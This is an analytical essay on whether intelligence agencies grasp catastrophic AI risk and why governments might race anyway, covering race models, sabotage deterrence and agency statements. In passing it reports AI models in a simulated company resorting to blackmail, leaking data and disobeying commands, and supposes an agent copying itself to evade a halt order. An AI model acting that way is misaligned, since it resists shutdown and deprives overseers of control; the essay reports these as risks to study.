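# Do intelligence agencies understand the risks of advanced AI, and do governments encourage it anyway?

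## What the claim is and what would count as evidence

Intelligence agencies gather and interpret information that a government cannot easily get by open means, and they warn its leaders of dangers. They now monitor advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI researchers and officials think that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or their successors could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because humans lose control of them. Governments fund AI, buy it and compete over it. These facts have led some people to suspect that state security bodies already know how dangerous the technology could become, and that governments favour its development anyway.

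People state the suspicion most plainly on internet forums about AI risk. In one thread, a commenter asked why anybody worried about OpenAI, DeepMind or Microsoft when nation-states were working in secret. The commenter cited Sentient, a programme of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US intelligence satellites, and asked what the NRO had now if it had Sentient in 2012. According to the NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019), a declassified summary, the software automates decisions on what satellites and other sensors should look at next. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, another forum post, calls the US defence and intelligence community "a top candidate" to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, and cites the Manhattan Project as the precedent. A commenter elsewhere put the probability that a government AI project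 on that model already exists above 0.999999. Opinion on the forums varies widely, though. One participant wrote "The government hasn't a clue" in a discussion headed *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*.

### Five claims inside one suspicion

People who voice the suspicion tend to run several claims together. In rough order of how much each asserts, they are:

1. Agencies have studied catastrophic AI risk.
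2. Agencies know more about that risk than the public does.
3. Agencies accept the risk knowingly.
4. Governments encourage AI development for reasons of security.
5. Agencies secretly steer that development.

The order is not strict. Governments often encourage AI openly, and they can do so even if none of their agencies has considered the risk of catastrophe. Studying a danger also does not imply accepting it, since an agency may study it in order to reduce it.

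Tolerance here means knowingly accepting a risk that one could reduce. Someone therefore tolerates a risk only if they know about it, have some power to reduce it, and choose not to use that power. Encouragement means government action that makes AI development faster or larger than it would otherwise be. Paying for a data centre that no company would have built qualifies, but buying chatbot licences for a ministry's clerks barely does. An official may tolerate the risk and encourage development with a clear conscience if he or she believes the race argument, which holds that a state should develop AI fast because it would be worse if a rival developed it first.

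### What agencies do, and who decides

Intelligence agencies do four main kinds of work. They collect information, analyse it, defend their own side's computer networks and attack other people's. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists 18 organisations in the US intelligence community. Two are independent and the other 16 belong to six government departments, including nine in the Department of Defense. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects and analyses foreign intelligence and carries out covert action when the President directs it. The Defense Intelligence Agency covers foreign militaries. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign signals. The NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes the agency's job as signals intelligence, cybersecurity and enabling computer network operations, so one agency handles collection, defence and attack.

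Because of that mixture, the NSA can have good reasons both to want and to fear an AI model that finds flaws in software. Such a model is useful to the staff who break into foreign systems but a problem for the staff who protect American ones.

Elected leaders and their appointees set policy. The U.S. Intelligence Community says on its website that it "does not make policy recommendations" and only informs decisions that others make. But the same statement also lists covert action and other intelligence activities the President may direct among its duties, so its role is not limited to informing policy. Still, an analyst who writes that frontier models are dangerous has no authority to slow their development, and a president may speed it up without having read the analyst's paper.

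Britain is a small example of the gap. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, spoke in October 2025 of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. The governing party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but ministers had published no bill to introduce them when the briefing was written. MI5 does not draft bills, and an outsider cannot tell from the delay alone what ministers made of the warning, so the delay does not show that they tolerated the risk.

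Any finding that "the government knows" has to specify who knows, whether a junior analyst, a director or a head of government. Another participant in the discussion of *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* called government too "large, diffuse, and incoherent" to know anything complicated, but allowed that certain teams or perhaps whole agencies might understand. The analytic standards of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also allow for disagreement by requiring analysts to tell readers about significant differences of judgement, for instance between two agencies.

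### Misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic AI risk covers at least two different dangers. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for example when a criminal gang has a model write the code that shuts down a hospital's network. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot reliably stop or correct. For example, staff at a company might intend no harm and order their AI agent to halt, but the agent then copies itself onto rented servers and they cannot find all the copies.

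Governments have drawn this distinction themselves. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which the House of Lords Library quotes, the signatory countries separated "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A system is aligned when it does what people want it to do. The Library's example of misalignment is a laboratory test in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside a simulated company, and the models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The test concerns behaviour that could lead to loss of control, but the researchers could switch the simulation off.

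There is no agreed threshold for how severe an event must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, uses the term only for scenarios in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest usage, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails counts. The same paper describes a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. "Deviation" covers harmful events without national-level consequences, "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

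The two dangers overlap somewhat, since a person could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control, but they mostly call for separate evidence. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Intelligence agencies routinely deal with hostile people. An agency that warns about AI-assisted hackers has shown that it understands misuse, but it may have no view on systems that nobody can stop. Even an official who says "loss of control" may mean only the mild end of Apollo's scale.

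### Four rival explanations

An agency might say little about catastrophe while its government spends heavily on AI. This could be because they know the risk and tolerate it, but four other explanations would also account for it.

The agency may not have noticed the risk. Its staff spend their days on foreign armies, terrorists and spies, and a hazard with no enemy behind it can fall outside everybody's job. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* warns against accepting this explanation too readily, because outsiders mostly see an agency's softer and less capable parts and take them for the whole. Internal plans that treat AI only as a foreign weapon or an office tool would support the explanation.

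Officials may also have considered the danger and doubted it, as some experts do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others hold that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An official who agrees with the second group may be badly wrong but has not knowingly accepted a catastrophe. Confidential papers that put the probability near zero would be evidence that officials held this view.

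Another possible explanation is that intelligence agencies are worried but lack the power to act. Analysts can warn, but they cannot order a company to stop training a model or a president to regulate one. Records of warnings that reached leaders and were ignored would fit this explanation. They would clear the agency, but the leaders could still be at fault.

Finally, officials may disagree among themselves. One unit may think the danger is grave, another may think it is science fiction, and a third may care only about staying ahead of China. The result can look like a decision to tolerate the risk even though no one made one. Dissenting notes in assessments, or agencies giving legislators different answers, would be evidence of such disagreement. These explanations can all be true at once, for different people in the same agency.

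### How far a piece of evidence moves the odds

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a method for choosing between explanations, which the intelligence community has since adopted to counter confirmation bias (Dhami et al., 2019). An analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each of them. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

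His example, which uses made-up evidence, is whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein is not evidence either way, because he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be evidence of retaliation, because they are more likely if a strike is coming.

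The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule for updating is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, posterior odds the odds after it. A ratio near 1 changes almost nothing.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The claim that an agency knows of the danger and tolerates it starts with a probability of 20 percent, as does each of its four rivals, so the prior odds on tolerance are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The table gives the chance of each of three findings under each explanation.

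| Explanation (all figures invented) | Agency stays silent for a year | Leaked paper describes the danger | Leaked record shows a choice to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and tolerates | 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.0200 |
| Has not noticed | 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.0002 |
| Doubts the danger | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Worries but lacks power | 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.0002 |
| Disagrees internally | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.0002 |
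| Average of the four rivals | 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 1.33 | 100 |
| Probability of tolerance afterwards | 22% | 25% | 96% |

Silence has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, which raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.28 and the probability from 20 to 22 percent. The change is small because agencies are silent about most things. The leaked record of a decision is improbable even if the claim is true, because such papers seldom get out, but it is a hundred times less probable if the claim is false (0.0002, to allow for a forgery or a draft that nobody adopted). The leaked record therefore raises the odds from 0.25 to 25, or 25 to 1.

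People are likely to misread the middle column. A leaked assessment that only describes the danger would be strong evidence that the agency had studied it, but almost no evidence of tolerance, because worried analysts without power write such assessments too.

People's conclusions depend partly on how likely they thought secret involvement was before seeing the evidence. Cremer (2023), an Oxford psychology researcher, listed in a set of slides what might make intelligence agencies a source of very large AI projects, including incentive, funds and data. Motive and means are a fair reason to start with higher odds of secret involvement, but they aren't evidence that it happened. The forum commenter, who starts with a probability of 0.999999, has odds of about a million to one that a project exists. A finding a hundred times more likely if no project exists would still leave those odds at about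 ten thousand to one.

### Silence and denial

Some versions of the suspicion treat an agency's silence as concealment and its denial as a cover story. But if silence is more likely under tolerance than under the rival explanations, a public statement must be less likely, because the chances of silence and speech add up to one under every explanation. With the invented figures, the chance of a public statement of any kind is 0.10 under tolerance and 0.20 under the rivals, so hearing one should cut the probability of tolerance from 20 percent to 11 percent.

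Denial and silence can both be evidence for the claim only if some third outcome, such as an open acknowledgement of the danger, would count against it strongly enough to offset them. People who would also treat an acknowledgement as a confession leave no outcome that could count against the claim, so no observation can test it.

This does not justify dismissing the possibility of secrecy. Heuer distinguishes hypotheses that nobody has proved from those that evidence has disproved. He gives deception as an example of the first, because an analyst should not expect to find evidence of a well-planned deception easily. He would keep considering the possibility at least until a systematic search had found nothing. The search has to be for things that would exist if the claim were true and that are hard to hide.

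### What to look for

| Claim | A finding that would support it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies have studied catastrophic AI risk | An agency head describes staff work on AI systems that escape control | Released planning papers cover AI only as a tool of foreign rivals |
| They know more than the public | A declassified assessment contains test results that no public source had at the time | Released assessments rest on published research and company reports |
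| They accept the risk knowingly | A record shows officials naming the danger and refusing a precaution within their power | A record shows the same officials pressing for the precaution and losing |
| Governments encourage AI for security reasons | An order or budget speeds up AI and gives a foreign rival as the reason | Internal papers show that officials chose the same measures for jobs and growth alone |
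| Agencies secretly steer development | Hidden contracts or instructions change what a company builds | Full access to a company's records shows no agency hand in its main research decisions |

Heuer also advises marking how easily somebody could fake or hide each item. Spending and signed orders are harder to fake than speeches, though a government can classify them. McCallum's remarks are a finding of the kind in the first row, at least for Britain, since he told his audience that MI5 was "on the case". He did not indicate what his staff had concluded.

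Much of the evidence that governments encourage advanced AI is public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". This is some evidence of encouragement, but a funded government order would be stronger evidence because the commission can only make recommendations.

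Secret government steering of AI companies is easy to confuse with monitoring. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a hypothetical in which a couple of officials visit each leading AI company and unofficially ask to follow its progress. Proof of such visits would support the claim that agencies know more than the public. It would be evidence of steering only if the visits changed what the companies built.

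## Why a government that sees the danger might still speed up

A government can believe that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and still want its own country to build it fast. The usual reason is the race argument, that it would be worse if a rival built it first. The rival can be another company, but according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the argument, people who make it mostly have China in mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's shorter version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has also made the argument.

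### The argument as a sum

The race argument compares two choices, racing and stopping. Let D be the cost of a catastrophe, and L the cost of a rival building the technology safely and gaining the upper hand. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if our side builds it, r the chance of catastrophe if the rival does, and q the chance that the rival builds it if we stop. Racing then has an expected cost of pD. Stopping costs nothing if the rival stops as well, and rD + (1 − r)L if the rival goes ahead. Racing looks better when

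pD < q(rD + (1 − r)L)

Suppose D is 100, L is 20 and r is 0.15. These figures are invented, although Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also give any state that races a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They chose that number as a reasonable reading of surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary enormously. The expected harm from a rival's project is then 15 + 17, or 32. If the government thinks the rival has an 80 percent chance of going ahead, the expected harm from stopping is 0.8 × 32 = 25.6, so racing looks better as long as its own risk of causing a catastrophe is below 25.6 percent. If it thinks the chance is only 20 percent, the limit drops to 6.4 percent.

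A government that puts its own risk at 20 percent would therefore race in the first case and stop in the second, even though it considers the technology equally dangerous in both. Its decision also depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory would be.

| Assumption | Highest own risk accepted if q = 0.8 | Highest own risk accepted if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example (D = 100, L = 20) | 25.6% | 6.4% |
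| Rival's safe win is as bad as catastrophe (L = 100) | 80% | 20% |
| Rival's safe win does no harm (L = 0) | 12% | 3% |
| Catastrophe is ten times worse (D = 1,000, L = 20) | 13.4% | 3.3% |

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of the second row. In it, the US government believes that building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental work) carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It also considers Chinese military dominance at least as bad as loss of control, so it builds, because 10 is less than 20. If it considered Chinese dominance less bad, with L at 20, it would not build, because 10 is more than 6.4.

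In the last two rows, the limit is close to q × r. A government that cares almost exclusively about avoiding catastrophe can still race, but only if it believes the technology is much safer in its own hands than in its rival's.

A government that has never heard of loss of control in effect treats the risk as zero, and it also races. Encouraging AI development is therefore weak evidence of what a government knows. An internal paper estimating the risk from the country's own projects would be much better evidence, because no government can calculate whether racing is worth the risk without such an estimate.

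### What the sum leaves out

The most serious omission is that racing changes the other numbers. Suppose a government thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance its rival will build the technology. If the rival's success would mean a loss of 32, the expected loss from stopping is 0.2 × 32, or 6.4. The government puts its own risk at 5 percent, judging by how its laboratories work now. Five is less than 6.4, so it races. The rival notices and races too. Both sides cut their testing, and the risk rises to 15 percent whoever wins. If each side is equally likely to win, the government's expected loss is now (0.5 × 15) + (0.5 × 32), or 23.5, compared with 6.4 if it had stopped.

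The rival is making a similar calculation, and our racing gives it reason to expect that we won't stop. Each government can be right about the other, even though its own racing is what keeps the other going. Evidence about China's intentions therefore matters a great deal, but people interpret it differently. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to the Alibaba chief executive's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence, whereas Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to it.

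A government that reasons this way also assumes that racing means winning, and it leaves out the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for decisions in a crisis and perhaps tempt weaker nuclear powers to automate launch decisions. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so both sides could enter a confrontation believing they were ahead. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which is another reason the existing dispute over the island could become a war.

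Governments also have more than two choices. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself better able to withstand whatever comes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. That would lower L in the sum. If L fell from 20 to 5, the risk worth accepting at q = 0.8 would fall from 25.6 to 15.4 percent.

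A government may also have reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with winning. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI. If it is the ambiguous period, getting through it quickly has some appeal. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

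### How a race raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

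A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's example.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that drops its precautions slightly is slightly more likely to win, but its AI is slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, these two effects balance at

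s = μ / (en)

with complete safety wherever the formula gives more than 1. More enmity and more teams mean fewer precautions. A larger μ means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less, so teams take more care.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader has to worry only about the team in second place. With a lead of Δ and enmity e, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, the level at which the runner-up no longer finds it worth taking more risk to overtake. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

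The table gives the chance of disaster for some sample values in the model's formulas.

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Having no information is safest in every row, because teams have more reason to take risks when they can see that the race is close. But in the last row, where enmity is low and cutting corners helps a team win, full information is safer than private information, because a team that knows only its own weakness takes risks to make up for it.

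Finding out how far a rival has got is a large part of an intelligence agency's job. In this model, an agency that does this well can make a close race more dangerous, even if nobody in the race wants that. But the model is very simple. The teams choose once, none can drop out, and their capabilities are random.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, 2024) takes up the same question for states. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites that article as showing that a change in what competitors know can promote cooperation. It matters whether competitors know more or less, and Roussel and colleagues side with the 2013 model, conjecturing that states less sure of who is ahead would have more reason to pause.

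### Whether both sides could hold back

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, both are likely to speed up. If the risks are larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so neither can prevent it by stopping. This is like setting q to 1 in the sum above, the assumption most favourable to racing.

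In Roussel and colleagues' model, states can either race to build superintelligence or pause. They measure the harm from losing control, C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If two states are evenly matched and fairly confident about what it takes to build superintelligence, each races whatever the other does when C is below about 1.6, and pauses whatever the other does when C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each does what it expects the other to do.

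In the worked example, C is 4 because the gap between catastrophe and a rival's safe win (80 points) is four times the gap between a rival's safe win and one's own (20 points). That government would therefore pause if it trusted its rival to do the same. If the paper's measure of technological uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, and the same government would pause even if its rival did not. In an unequal race, the leader may pause while the state behind sees a chance to catch up.

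The paper also claims that a pause is becoming more plausible because losing control of AI looks increasingly damaging. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the founding of government safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence, since a government can sign a declaration and open an institute while speeding up development. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

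Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the race argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and put survival first. They argue that these premises make racing a mistake. A rival would see an AI that could cancel its nuclear deterrent as a threat to its existence. The rival could erase the lead by stealing the work, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project. If security is too tight for theft, it has a reason to attack the data centres before the project finishes.

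The United States could avoid this only if the rival failed to notice, if it could hide the project, or if the rival thought it was winning. If the rival hadn't noticed, the United States would have no reason to race. A project with such large data centres would be very hard to hide. And the rival would stay confident of winning only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

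Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely, and would be worse, if AI can give a state a decisive advantage. To beat every other country's military and AI systems at once, an AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving very little time for methods of control to keep up. Even if the state kept control of the AI, a few people would have the means to dominate their own country as well as others.

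Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in nine. Inspectors could miss a great deal and still give a state that much confidence. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

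The argument's obvious weakness is that its conclusion depends on the payoffs. A government that expects to win quickly and safely will prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and then it is in a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make it easier to inspect. That is doubtful if companies build superintelligence as the next version of a commercial product, and Abraham and colleagues describe AGI as the explicit goal of technology companies in several countries.

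According to *The Manhattan Trap*, most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China when it was published, and had not adopted a race to superintelligence. Either aim can lead a government to support chips, data centres and AI research, and that support can lead to superintelligence even if nobody in government has chosen it as a goal.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes that states rely on threats of sabotage until they can agree on something better. It describes this arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. As quoted in Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.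 If the threat worked, a state would have little chance of winning by racing, and the race argument would be much weaker.

Such a policy would give intelligence agencies a central part, because it depends on detecting the rival's project and being able to disable it. Officials have at least heard the idea. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report came out of a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in March 2025, with security and intelligence officials among about 30 participants. It recommends considering "protocols for scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that an attack on an AI project would be less likely to start a war by accident.

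Critics doubt that the threat would be credible, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine either superpower bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over work that looks harmless. They say this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would lower the risk of a preventive war but create a problem for MAIM, because a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't threaten anyone over it.

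*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a one-shot game. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misaligned AI. So sabotage may well happen without producing the stable standoff that MAIM is meant to create.

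### Why armed forces underrate loss of control

Most of these models treat a state as a single player weighing the consequences of its choices, but real states don't act that way. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's limits and note that American parties are also trying to win the next presidential election. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have habits of their own. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, described one in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

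The American military pursues technological superiority over every possible opponent, partly because superiority deters attack. Danzig objects that deterrence works on people who mean harm but doesn't prevent accidents. New technologies that are complex, opaque and interact with each other will produce accidents, unexpected behaviour and openings for sabotage. Other countries soon copy them, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety. He expects the pursuit of superiority to raise the risk of losing control, and he sees no way to eliminate that risk or even estimate it reliably.

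If he is right, the race calculation has two more problems. Nobody can estimate p reliably, so officials can pick a value that suits the decision they already prefer. And winning doesn't remove the risk from the rival's AI, because the rival builds its own version soon afterwards and its accidents can cross borders.

Danzig also has little faith in the standard reassurance that a human will stay "in the loop" and approve important actions. According to Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), he thinks that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late. He wants designers to build in safeguards from the start, as they did for nuclear weapons, and the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for enemies to preparing for accidents.

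He uses "loss of control" to mean more than an AI system that nobody can stop. The term also covers synthetic biology, autonomous systems, and ordinary accidents that people eventually clear up. His argument is a good reason to expect military planners to give too little weight to dangers that don't come from an enemy, but it doesn't show that they have considered the risk of an AI catastrophe and decided to accept it.

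### Incentives inside an agency

Like the race argument, an agency's own interests can favor faster AI development. The explanation below is an inference from what agencies do and how governments judge them, not from records of decisions about AI.

The strongest of these incentives is probably to avoid blame. Intelligence agencies exist largely to prevent surprise. If China announced a breakthrough that nobody had predicted, legislators would look for the officials who should have predicted it, but if American policy raised the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by one percentage point, nobody could trace that to a particular official. L is therefore larger for the official than for the country. In the worked sum, raising L from 20 to 60 lifts the acceptable risk at q = 0.8 from 25.6 to 52.8 percent. This can happen even if the official isn't cynical. But blame can also make people cautious,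 since an agency that had dismissed warnings about loss of control would look just as bad after a serious incident.

The NSA both attacks and defends networks, which gives it a particular reason to want powerful models early. A model that finds software flaws threatens the agency's defenders, but they can also use it to find the flaws first. The agency's attackers and defenders may disagree about who else should have access, but neither group gains much by arguing that nobody should build the model. The agency is therefore likely to focus on theft and misuse.

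Budget incentives can push either way. Asking for money to counter a named rival is easier than asking for money to counter a hazard that may never appear, and a unit that calls its own programme too dangerous is arguing for its own closure. But a unit that tests models for dangerous behaviour has a strong reason to say that testing is urgent. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig discusses how rigid divisions in the US Department of War (the Defense Department) lead it to give too little weight to cyber and AI. An organisation like that could be slow to see the dangers of AI as well as its uses.

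Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Estimates of how close China is to catching up may depend on classified sources, so most of the scientists who could challenge these estimates never see them. Estimates of the danger in American models depend heavily on what the companies disclose. An official may therefore be weighing secret reports about China against a company's assurances about its own product.

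*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a planning scenario in which some national security officials know that AI could start improving itself so fast that people lose control of it. They rank this danger below China and AI-enabled weapons, and spend most of their time on misuse and competition. Meanwhile a company, afraid of being overtaken, hands much of its AI research to a system it can't reliably oversee. The officials are fictional, so they aren't evidence about real ones. They are also hard to classify, because they noticed the danger but never decided to accept it. Whether they tolerated it would depend on whether they understood that they had the power to do more.

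## What Western agencies have said in public

The officials in that scenario are invented, but real agencies and their chiefs have spoken publicly about AI several times since 2023. They have talked mostly about hostile people using AI and about China, much less about accidents, and only in a few sentences about systems that escape control.

### Misuse

In October 2023, a week before hosting the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, the British government published three papers on frontier AI. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, names intelligence assessments as a source for only one of them, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*. In that paper, officials expected generative AI to make attackers more capable and their attacks more effective. They thought fake media could erode trust in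 government, and that physical dangers would probably grow as AI became part of critical infrastructure. They called the total risk "significant" and considered it highly likely that regulation was failing to anticipate what would come next.

These judgements covered only about two years, and the main one was about people with bad intentions, as one would expect from intelligence staff.

The head of MI5 gave more detail two years later in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025). He said would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, while states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. He said MI5's own staff use AI to search collected images for the one with a gun in it, and to search large volumes of suspects' messages for a phrase that reveals an assassination plot.

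The most urgent language came on 22 June 2026 from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (2026), the close intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Australia's version of the statement names each signatory's parent body. All but one of the agencies belong to larger organisations that also spy: GCHQ in Britain, the Communications Security Establishment in Canada, the Australian Signals Directorate, New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau and the NSA in the United States. The exception is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body.

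The signatories expect frontier models to exceed what industry anticipates and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They reason that a software flaw is most dangerous after someone discovers it and before users install the fix. If AI lets attackers exploit a flaw sooner, a company that takes six weeks to update its systems is exposed for most of that time. The agencies therefore tell companies to install updates faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, deal with software that no longer gets fixes, restrict access and rehearse for a break-in. They admit that none of this advice is new. They also urge companies to use AI in their own defences, which encourages AI development only indirectly.

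The line about months refers to hacking, though it could easily be quoted as an official forecast of AGI or catastrophe. The agencies give no evidence for it. They may have relied on secret tests, briefings from AI companies or published results. A US order from the same month lets the NSA's director designate models for voluntary early access by the government, so officials may increasingly see results before the public does. But the statement by itself does little to show that the agencies know more about AI-assisted hacking than outside experts, although it is good evidence that they take it seriously.

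The agencies do not mention loss of control, and do not ask any company to slow down or hold back a model. They were writing mainly for boards and executives who have networks to protect, most of whom could do nothing about loss of control or about how quickly companies develop and release models.

### China and America's own models

US law requires the intelligence community to report every year on worldwide threats to national security. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) based its latest *Annual Threat Assessment* on information available by 14 March 2026. About one page of the 34-page report covers AI.

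That page presents AI largely as a contest. The agencies write that leading in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", while other powers' progress challenges its economy and security. They call China "the most capable competitor" and say it aims to take the lead by 2030. The introduction to the technology chapter mentions "new risks" that need serious analysis and mitigation from the outset, but the agencies don't name an American AI model or company as a source of danger anywhere in the document.

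Even rivals' use of AI gets little space. The cyber section covers Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers and ransomware gangs but doesn't mention AI. The section on weapons of mass destruction discusses synthetic biology and gene editing but doesn't mention AI either. The AI section has only a brief remark that the technology could help people design weapons and could influence cyber operations.

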